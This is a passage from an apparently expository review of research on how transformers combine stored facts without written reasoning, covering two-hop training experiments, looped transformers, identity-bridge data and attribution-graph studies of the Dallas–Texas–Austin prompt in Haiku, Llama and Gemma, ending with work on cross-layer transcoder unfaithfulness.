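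The researchers divided the people into two groups, exposed and held-out. The training text contained single facts about both groups, but it could include two-hop statements only about the exposed group. The friends and enemies of held-out people were all held out too. The researchers wrote every biography in five ways, because earlier work had found that models need this variety to recall single facts reliably.

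The researchers trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on nine mixtures of text, some of which also stated facts as triples in a standard format called RDF. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested them on everyone else. The table gives four of the results.

| Text added to the biographies | Two-hop, exposed people | Single facts, held-out people | Two-hop, held-out people |
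| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences that name the friend or enemy | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Two-hop sentences that don't name them | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Both kinds, as sentences and triples | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Two-hop accuracy for held-out people was 1% to 2% with all nine mixtures. Some of the models had also lost many of these people's single facts, which could explain part of the failure. But one model with a design like Llama's recalled 99% of those facts and still got only 1% of the two-hop questions right. Making GPT-2 about six times larger didn't help.

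Even the 76% may not reflect much reasoning. The training text contained two-hop statements about exposed people, so the model could have remembered some of these statements instead of combining facts. Karmim and colleagues suspect that it learned associations for particular people rather than a general method. Three-hop accuracy was only 1% to 2% for both groups, which supports their suspicion.

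It is less clear why sentences that name the friend were useless on their own. When a sentence names the friend before giving the friend's birthday, the model can predict the birthday from the name with a single lookup, so it never has to work out who the friend is. The model can't rely on that lookup when the name is left out.

### Longer chains

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yuekun Yao and colleagues measured how much training longer chains require. Their larger dataset had 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained each GPT-2 model from scratch on all the individual facts and a sample of questions with the same chain length, then tested it on other questions of that length.

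They began with 20,000 two-hop questions and tried multiples of that number for longer chains. The table gives the smallest number they tried that produced at least 80% accuracy. The numbers in the last column don't include the shorter questions those models trained on first.

| Hops | Combinations of relations per person | Questions needed | Questions needed after training on shorter chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
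| 2 | 400 | 20,000 | |
| 3 | 8,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

With 1 million four-hop questions, half as many, accuracy was only 6.3%. The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the number of facts in a chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. Introducing short questions before long ones cut the amount of training data needed for four hops by 95%, while mixing them from the start helped only a little.

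These models worked through the hops in order, using deeper layers for later hops, a pattern that is hard to confirm in large models. Patches that changed the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, and patches that changed the second had the most effect in layers 2 and 3.

Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, the number of layers L needed for k hops satisfies

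L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on the entity in the question. The required depth therefore grows in proportion to k, unlike in the logarithmic scheme for links stated in the prompt. But the bound says little about short chains. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would allow a single layer to handle any chain of realistic length. The layer-by-layer pattern in the experiments is better evidence that each hop uses up depth.

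Models seem to learn this skill slowly from ordinary text. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's best 8-billion-parameter models scored only about 50% on the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, where chance is 33%, after training on a trillion tokens, even with no unrelated text in the prompt.

The prompt stated the facts, so the upper layers' lack of a stored copy of them can't explain the result. The models may simply have seen too few examples of this kind of reasoning. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining, because later training tends to improve skills a model already has.

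### Repairing the upper layers

If small models fail because their upper layers can't look up isolated facts from a bridge, teaching those layers to do so should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues collected layer-5 states for entities and relations from a fully trained model. For each isolated fact, they fed the matching pair of states directly into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to produce the answer. They alternated this with ordinary training so the model would keep its other abilities.

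This took 7,750 steps, compared with the original 3.5 million, and substantially raised accuracy on both kinds of question the model had failed. The model still saw no two-hop questions containing the isolated facts. The result supports the diagnosis, although the method amounts to giving the upper layers the copy of the facts they lacked.

In a variation on this repair, the researchers fed the entities' ordinary token vectors, instead of internal states, into the upper four layers. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on questions where only the second hop was isolated, but fell from over 80% to about 6% where only the first hop was isolated. The extra training had apparently made the upper layers worse at using the bridges that the lower layers produce.

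### Running the same layers again

Looping avoids the need for a second copy. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, computes

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁾)

where f is the whole stack of shared layers and h⁽ʳ⁾ is the set of activations after r passes. A fact stored once in f is available on every pass. Wang and colleagues had already found in 2024 that sharing weights between the first four and last four layers let a model use isolated facts, though it took much longer to learn this than to combine the other facts.

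Zhang and colleagues used the same arrangement, which makes an 8-layer model equivalent to four layers run twice. They also tested it on text built from real facts in Wikidata5M, a large database.

| First hop | Second hop | Looped model, invented facts | Looped model, Wikidata text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | 97% | 98% |
| Combined | Isolated | 97% | 79% |
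| Isolated | Isolated | 84% | 66% |

Elsewhere, the paper reports lower scores for the looped model on invented facts, about 80% with an isolated first hop and 60% with two isolated hops, but the improvement is large with either set of scores.

Looping also changed how the model represents the bridge. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the bridge's state at layer 5 and its state at layer 1 when the prompt names that entity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. In an ordinary transformer, then, the state for "Texas" as the result of a lookup can be very different from the state for "Texas" as a word in the prompt. This is also why the linear maps for single facts can't be chained. Sharing the layers forces the two states closer together, because the same weights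 have to work on both.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, varied the number of passes. With one pass, a 4-layer model never learned to combine isolated facts. It learned to after about 7,000 epochs (runs through the training data) with two passes, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary 8-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the two-pass model, never learned to. The bridge was readable in the 8-layer model even for isolated facts, so it again failed at the second hop.

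The team also tested looping on longer chains, using a smaller set of 200 entities and 10 relations. They introduced each chain length only after the model had mastered the previous one. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops. When the researchers ran it for more passes than in training, it could answer questions with up to 24 hops, longer than any it was trained on.

They generated only 15,000 questions for each length, so the amount of data needed doesn't always grow as steeply as Yao and colleagues found, though the two datasets are different. A version that varied the number of passes during training still took over 1.3 million training steps to learn up to four hops, then needed relatively few more to reach 19. It may have been learning an operation that it could reuse.

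As the model makes more passes, the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score grows to a peak and then shrinks, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The peak is lower for longer chains, so extra passes can more easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. They had some success stopping the loop when the prediction is both stable and confident.

Looping gives the second hop access to every fact, but the bridge entity could still arrive in a form the layers can't use well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) tests this by decoding the bridge from a looped model's activations and inserting its token vector back into the computation. This nearly closes the remaining gap between combined and isolated facts, with no further training. The model evidently had the facts it needed but couldn't use them well because of the bridge's form. Back-patching also feeds the bridge back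 in, but leaves it in its late-layer form.

### The identity bridge

Another way to deal with the mismatch is to change the training data. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, point out that the usual data doesn't force a model to represent an entity the same way when it is the answer to a question as when it starts one. They trained models on single facts, with no two-hop questions. When they took the state that a model produced for the bridge and inserted it in place of the bridge's token in a second-hop fact, the model could not continue from it.

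They then added examples in which the input and the correct output are the same bridge entity. They call these examples an identity bridge. In the simplest setting, accuracy on unseen two-hop questions rose to nearly 100%.

However, the models weren't necessarily taking two steps. Lin and colleagues found that a much simpler model behaved similarly. In it, each token in the question adds a fixed score to every possible output, and the model picks the output with the highest total. The invented numbers below show how it can answer a two-hop question.

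| Source of score | Right bridge | Other bridges | Right answer | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First relation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second relation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

The relations determine the type of output, and the subject then adds slightly more to the right answer's score than to the others. The model never looks up the bridge entity. If the subject contributed equally to every answer's score, the answers would all tie at 6.

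That preference comes indirectly from the identity examples. Training on them makes a bridge entity raise its own score, while training on the second-hop facts makes the same entity raise the score of its answer. The first-hop fact makes the subject raise the bridge's score. Because training favours simple tables of scores with shared structure, the subject comes to raise the answer's score as well. Lin and colleagues proved that, in this simplified model with a large number of entities, the right answer always wins with the identity examples and never wins without them.

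*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting. When training includes identity examples, the subject and bridge develop similar representations and the model can answer two-hop questions. The model fails without these examples, and the representations stay almost at right angles.

The shortcut gets weaker when each subject has more possible answers. In models with designs like those of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma, accuracy fell steadily as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine. This makes sense, because scoring each token separately is a poor way to work out which of a subject's answers goes with which relation. Starting from smaller weights or using stronger weight decay recovered much of the accuracy in GPT-2. These changes also brought the state after the first hop closer to the bridge's own state, so the resulting models may rely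 less on the shortcut.

### A repair that changes only where facts appear

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, closed the gap in an ordinary 8-layer transformer without looping it or training its layers separately. In the usual data, a single fact always starts at the first position. They added a copy of every fact, with a placeholder that shifted it to the positions used by the second hop of a two-hop question. With 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered questions about isolated facts as well as those about combined facts.

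They then removed parts of the new data:

- When they shifted only the isolated facts, the model failed on questions about those facts.
- When they shifted all the combined facts but only some of the isolated ones, it partly succeeded.
- When they shifted everything but removed the two-hop training questions, it failed on both kinds of fact.

The identity bridge also failed on this dataset when the training data had no two-hop questions. So the model doesn't seem to learn composition from the shifted facts alone. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the model learns a second-hop operation from the two-hop questions, and that the shared format then lets it apply this operation to the isolated facts.

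This complicates the diagnosis, because the shifted facts still enter at the first layer as ordinary tokens. The lower layers could look them up as before and leave the upper layers with nothing to learn, but that isn't what happens. The shift may lead the model to delay the lookup until the upper layers, or to represent the bridge more like an ordinary token. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that an ordinary transformer can use isolated facts in a second hop, so its design alone doesn't explain the failure.

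### Do large models have the same problem?

Large models often combine real facts without written reasoning, so they must have at least partly overcome this problem. But some of their failures fit the pattern seen in small models. In the fine-tuning experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B could sometimes connect the invented Nadia to the real Odersky, but no model could combine two invented facts from separate documents.

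If ordinary text had already used the fact about Odersky as a second hop, the Nadia question has an isolated first hop and a combined second hop, which small models can usually handle. They fail on the questions about two invented facts because the second hop is isolated. By the same reasoning, they should also fail when a real first fact is followed by an invented second one. Wang and colleagues suggest that their results could also explain why large models show stronger evidence of the first hop than of the second.

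But the conditions for success can't be as strict in large models. The small models needed several two-hop training questions per fact. Zhang and colleagues note that one well-known collection of questions about real facts has only about 0.5 such questions per fact, and they had to select an unusually dense part of Wikidata for their own test. The facts in Greenblatt's questions are also unlikely to have been combined in ordinary text, yet the best models answered many of them.

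Variety in the training text may be part of the reason. A real fact appears at many positions and in many kinds of sentence, which might have the same effect as shifting the facts did in the placeholder experiment. Simple rewording isn't enough, though. Karmim and colleagues used five versions of every biography, and their models still failed on held-out people. Long documents that mention several related facts might help more, but the researchers leave that question open.

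The second sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that large models may also store facts in more than one place. These layers were usually deeper, where a second hop needs the facts to be, but nobody has shown that models use them to answer multi-hop questions.

Ordinary pretraining probably also provides something like the identity bridge, since names recur in much of the training text. Lin and colleagues tested whether versions of the open model OLMo 2 could repeat a given token and concluded that pretraining teaches this kind of mapping.

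They also fine-tuned large models on single facts and tested for the shortcut by leaving the first relation out of the prompt. For example, they asked in which city a novel "was born", without mentioning its author. Fine-tuning made the author's birthplace a more likely answer, especially for questions that the model had newly learned to answer correctly. Some of the correct answers from large models may therefore depend on a direct link between the novel and the city. But a model might also infer the author from the context and then take both steps, so the test doesn't show which route it used.

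## Dallas, Texas, Austin: a two-step answer traced feature by feature

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic mapped how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, both active at once.

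With a probe or Patchscopes, researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. An attribution graph starts from the model's answer and traces back through the features that contributed to it, so researchers could find Texas among them without having searched for it.

### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues train a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks with units that are easier to label than neurons. This network is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and its units are the features in the graph. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

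aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗa₁ + D₂,ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ is the list of feature activations at that layer, and ŷₗ is the transcoder's approximation of the layer's MLP output. The matrix E determines what features read, and D determines what they write. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder is trained to match the real MLP outputs while keeping few features active. The Haiku transcoder has 30 million features, of which usually only about a hundred are active at each token.

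The transcoder's imitation of the MLPs is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder for that model. On prompts where the original model was right but not very confident, the altered model predicted the same next token only half the time.

To study a single prompt, they make two corrections. First, they run the original model, record the gap between each real MLP output and its imitation, and add that gap back as an "error node". Second, they freeze the attention patterns, so every head copies from the same positions, in the same proportions, as in the original run. They freeze the model's rescaling steps too. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may react differently when someone changes a feature.

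With attention and rescaling frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. Each edge in the graph is a single number:

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source feature and wₛₜ measures how well the directions that s writes match the direction that t reads, including any route through the frozen attention heads. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its total input. The invented numbers below show how this could work for a feature that makes the model say "Austin".

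| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| "Say a capital" | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Dallas | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Error node | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

The feature is active if its threshold is 4. Without Texas the total would be 2.6, and without "say a capital" it would be 3.2, so the feature needs both. Adding inputs and then applying a threshold can therefore make an answer depend on two facts about the prompt at once.

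Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces the computation back to an error node can't trace it any further.

A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that contribute most to the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, with only a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour the graph explains. But hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain, so researchers sort features with similar roles into groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

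### The graph for the Dallas prompt

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features for this prompt into six groups: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The capital group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", and another that responds to its equivalents in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "say a capital" features push the model to output the name of a capital. One favours US state capitals, and another national capitals.

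None of the features in the Texas group is specific to Dallas or Austin. One, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. One feature in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it there because its strongest effect on the output is to promote the word "Austin".

The main connections in the graph are:

- Dallas features, with some help from state features, activate Texas features.
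- Capital features activate "say a capital" features.
- Texas and "say a capital" features both raise the probability of "Austin". They do this directly and also by activating "say Austin" features.
- Dallas features also activate "say Austin" features directly, bypassing Texas.

The first three connections make up the two-step route, and the last is the shortcut.

In the second hop, Texas features promote things related to Texas, "say a capital" features promote capitals, and Austin gets support from both. This doesn't look like a lookup in which a "capital of" operation takes Texas as its input. Chughtai and colleagues had found similar overlapping support in the recall of single facts.

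The graph also suggests how Haiku avoids the mismatch that stops two linear maps from chaining. Its Texas features respond to many contexts involving the state, so they may be closer to what the model computes when it reads "Texas" in a prompt, and later features could use them in the same way. This interpretation rests on the feature labels, and the researchers did not test it directly.

Even this account greatly simplifies the graph. For instance, the full version contains a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely just as the model is about to output it. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence.

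### Suppressing one group at a time

An attribution graph describes the corrected imitation of Haiku, so it provides only hypotheses about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested these hypotheses by changing features in Haiku. They had already fixed the labels and groups, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. In each test, they set the features in one group to minus two times their normal activations.

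| Group suppressed | Most likely next tokens |
| --- | --- |
| None | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | Nothing above 11%; Austin 6% |
| Capital | Texas 66% |
| "Say a capital" | Texas 76% |
| State | Austin 91% |

Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the wrong state capitals, while suppressing the capital features usually made it name the right state instead of a capital. The two kinds of information are therefore at least partly separate. The effects inside the network fit this. Suppressing Dallas reduced the Texas and "say Austin" features to zero but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and suppressing capital had little effect on the Texas features.

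The Dallas test can't distinguish the two routes, because both start at Dallas. The Texas test is more informative because it leaves the Dallas features active, so the shortcut should still be available. Yet the probability of Austin fell from 98% to 6%.

The test shows that the Texas features can control the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the original 98% came from each route, so the shortcut may still matter. Setting the features to a negative value removes their support for Austin and also makes them count against it. In the invented example, changing Texas from 3 to −6 turns its contribution from 2.4 into −4.8, and the total falls from 5.0 to −2.2. Even a shortcut ten times as strong would not bring the total back up to 4.

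Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is also automatic. The intervention holds the model at altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence.

### Replacing Texas with California

If Haiku uses Texas to find Austin, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital it names. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California in the middle and Sacramento at the end. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability.

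They repeated the experiment with four other places. Each time, they set the Texas features to −2 times their normal strength and activated the new place's features at the strength shown.

| Features added | City in the source prompt | Strength | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria 92% |
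| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

These results are the best evidence that the middle step affects the answer. The prompt still contains "Dallas", and no memorised link from Dallas leads to Constantinople. Merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the right capital five times.

The three places that are not US states needed features four times as strong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit that the Dallas prompt activates. That would make sense in terms of the edge formula, because a feature with a quarter of the weight needs four times the activation to make the same contribution:

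2 × 0.8 = 8 × 0.2 = 1.6

One possible reason is that the prompt is about a state, and some of the active "say a capital" features particularly favour US state capitals, so they would boost Victoria and Beijing less than Sacramento. The level of government doesn't seem to matter, since British Columbia is a province, much like a state, yet needed the same strength as a country or an empire. Another possibility is that the transcoder captures these places less completely, so researchers have to exaggerate the part it does capture. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and activations this far outside the normal range are weaker evidence about how the model usually works.

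All five swaps use prompts about capitals. A California feature could therefore pass the test by promoting Sacramento directly, without representing the state in a way that other operations can use. A prompt about the largest city would help check this, because features that represent California should then produce Los Angeles. The suppression tests partly address this concern. With the capital features suppressed, the model said "Texas", so it evidently had the state available as well as the answer.

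### Individual neurons in Llama

The result might still depend on the transcoder, which is a separate network with its own errors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore traced the same task through a model's own neurons. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 50 questions about the capital of the state containing a given city.

Most researchers avoid analyzing individual neurons because of superposition. Arora and colleagues argue that this is partly due to which activations people have examined. An MLP block computes a long list of neuron activations, then compresses them into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the compressed vector, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. On a grammar test, circuits made from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those coordinates.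 With a better way of scoring importance, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

The scoring method multiplies each neuron's activation by its effect on the output, calculated with the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps frozen. This is close to how edges are calculated in an attribution graph. But the method uses the model's own neurons instead of an imitation of the model, so it needs no error nodes.

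For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by another AI system, were particularly meaningful. These 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as in Haiku.

| Group | Neurons | Layers (numbered 0 to 31) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
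| "Say a capital" | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| "Say Austin" | 3 | 30, 31 |

The neurons appear across the layers in roughly the expected order, with Dallas before Texas and Austin last. Their labels are loose, though. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'".

The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. This result was clearer than in Haiku, where the same test left no obvious answer. The state features also had little effect on Haiku's answer. Perhaps "Dallas" in a question about capitals is nearly enough to lead a model to Texas without the word "state".

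These group tests cover only the Dallas example. Arora and colleagues tested one layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group across all 50 questions. It responds to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most of the examples, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas, by multiplying the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2.

They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals internally. The experiment does show that the state is available as an answer when the push towards a capital changes. But the neuron might only help choose between two answers the model has already found, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama computes Austin from Texas.

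The study's strength as a replication is that it found similar groups in a different company's model, using different units. Its weakness is that the researchers knew the original six groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, and nobody has shown that the other 234 would fit the same explanation.

### An open-source version on Gemma

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, free software for building attribution graphs, and demonstrated it on the Dallas prompt. Two of them also worked on the original study. The team used Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, with a transcoder of 2.5 million features. They again found Texas features in the graph, and California features when they changed Dallas to Oakland.

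They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original activation. The top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%, with Austin still at 9%. The effect is in the same direction as in Haiku but weaker, and it required a much larger intervention.

The Texas features that they changed were at the "Dallas" token, where Biran and colleagues had used Patchscopes to find bridge entities. In the published graph, these features range from layer 4 to layer 20, so naming a single layer at which Texas appears would be misleading. This spread may be one reason methods for finding the first layer where an entity is readable give such variable results.

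### How far one example goes

Lindsey and colleagues call the Dallas case an existence proof. At least one commercial model, on at least one prompt, represents an unstated bridge entity and uses it to choose an answer. The case doesn't show how often this happens, even within Haiku.

The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected the published examples from these successes. Haiku didn't necessarily use a shortcut on the other three-quarters, because the method can fail for many reasons. At the time, it couldn't handle prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, and it lost information at every step of a long chain of reasoning. Transcoders can also misrepresent the number of steps in a computation.

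Obscure subjects are also hard to trace, because a transcoder is less likely to have learned features for them and error nodes then dominate the graph. This is a problem for research on multi-hop reasoning, which relies on obscure and invented facts to rule out memorised answers. The Dallas prompt is easy to trace because its facts are familiar, but that familiarity also makes a shortcut likely. Even the graphs in the paper contain significant contributions from error nodes.

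Sorting features into groups also takes judgement. Putting a feature about Texan law in the Texas group is reasonable for this prompt, but the feature may do something different in another. Lindsey and colleagues call this manual step subjective and say it probably loses information. The interventions show that the chosen groups have sensible effects, but a different grouping might have passed the same tests.

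Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at several organisations later reviewed this line of work and called attribution graphs "execution traces", meaning records of one run of the model. A graph can show the steps that led to Austin, but it doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general. They also list binding as an open question.

That question arises even in the Dallas prompt, where the model has to apply each relation to the right entity. In the graph, "capital" leads to "say a capital", but "state" doesn't lead to a similarly prominent "say a state" group. If it did, the model might answer "Texas", as it does when researchers suppress the capital features. The graph shows that the model processes the two words differently, but not how it determines which relation comes last.

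The gap is larger when a prompt involves more than one entity. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas and then the largest city in the state containing Oakland. Texas, California, "say a capital" and "say a large city" could all be active. If each of them adds 2 to every answer that fits it, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Support | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | Texas + capital | 4 |
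| Houston | Texas + large city | 4 |
| Sacramento | California + capital | 4 |
| Los Angeles | California + large city | 4 |

Addition alone can't pick out Austin as the first answer. The model must also bring Texas and "say a capital" together at the right position and keep the other two from interfering. Attention could do this by copying only the relevant information there, but an attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given. The interventions that Ameisen and colleagues describe also keep those patterns frozen, so they can't show how the model selects that information.

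## When the tracing tool turns two steps into one

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt shows Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin, and changing the Texas features in Haiku changed its answer. On other prompts, the same tool may leave out the middle step. The features in these graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which can sometimes score better in training by linking the first step directly to the last, even if the model it imitates takes both steps.

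Such a graph can match all of a model's outputs and still misrepresent how the model produces them. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms put a list in the same order. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point about CLTs. If two mechanisms give the same outputs in every test, comparing outputs can't show which one the model uses. The comparison reveals even less for a graph of a single prompt because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the error nodes guarantee a match.

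Transcoders are trained to match the output of every MLP block, not just the final answer. Olah argues that this limits how far a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's, since two sorting algorithms whose memory matches after every step are probably the same algorithm. But this constraint is weaker in a CLT, where features from an early layer can supply the output of a later one.

### What the training rewards

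Ameisen and colleagues train the CLT, whose features can write to their own layer and all later ones, to minimise

loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum is the reconstruction error, the squared gap between each layer's real MLP output yₗ and the CLT's approximation ŷₗ. The second is the sparsity penalty, which covers every feature i at every layer. The feature's activation is aᵢ, and wᵢ consists of the vectors it writes to the different layers, joined end to end. The constants λ and c control the penalty's strength and shape.

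The penalty on a feature grows slowly as it writes to more layers, for two reasons. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the length of wᵢ is only √N, and the tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty on any one feature can't exceed λ. The table gives the penalty in units of λ, assuming that c and all activations are 1.

| Layers written to | One feature for all of them | A separate feature for each |
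| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.05 |

This is useful when a model repeats information over many layers, because one feature can replace a string of near copies. But the incentive to use one feature is the same when that feature writes "Texas" to one layer and "Austin" to a later one.

### A circuit with a known middle step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a network whose workings they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP layer compares the inputs within each pair:

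e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so e is 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The other three work the same way. The second layer then combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Suppose the inputs are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, i is 0.

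A transcoder could describe this network faithfully with five features, one each for e, f, g, h and i. It could also use a lookup table, in which each feature activates on one complete combination of inputs and writes the correct results to both layers. Twelve features are enough, because the four combinations in which neither pair differs need no output. The accompanying table counts the active features under each description.

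| Inputs | Combinations | Active, two steps | Active, lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The lookup table needs more features in total but has fewer active at a time, and the penalty applies only to active ones.

The trained CLT also learned a lookup table, though a somewhat different one. Lange and colleagues gave it 32 features per layer and rescaled the activations, so even "off" values were no longer zero. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features, about two of them at a time, and no second-layer features. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can write only to their own layer, kept both steps.

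The difference between the two descriptions matters, even though a single layer could compute this function, because they imply different results when the middle values are erased. In the actual network, erasing e, f, g and h before the second layer reads them makes i drop to 0. In the CLT's description, i comes directly from the original four inputs, so erasing the middle values should change nothing.

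In the Dallas case, the equivalent would be a Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the middle layers and "Austin" to the late ones. The graph would then show a direct link from Dallas to Austin, as it would for a memorised shortcut. The graph for Haiku contains such a link, which this bias could have created or strengthened. The bias is less likely to explain the Texas features, because it removes middle steps rather than adding them.

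### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small, with about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

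They also traced several dozen prompts in Gemma-2 2B, using a public per-layer transcoder and a public CLT. Contributions to the model's top answer built up steadily from layer to layer with the per-layer transcoder, but nearly all of them came from features in the first two layers with the CLT.

We would expect both results if CLTs skip steps, but even a faithful CLT would rely somewhat more on early-layer features. If a model computes something in layer 1 and only repeats it afterwards, a single layer 1 feature is the right description, and everything that feature writes to later layers counts as a contribution from layer 1.

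A newer model shows a milder imbalance. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Their main version allows exactly 360 active features per token, and training determines how they are divided among the layers. Layer 3 got 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer got only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues link the early-layer surplus to the effect Lange and colleagues described. But the middle layers got about as many features as layer 3, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16. A version with a sparsity penalty peaked at the same layer. So the CLT had not moved most of the computation to the first few layers, though it could still have skipped particular steps.

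#### Two accounts of one prediction

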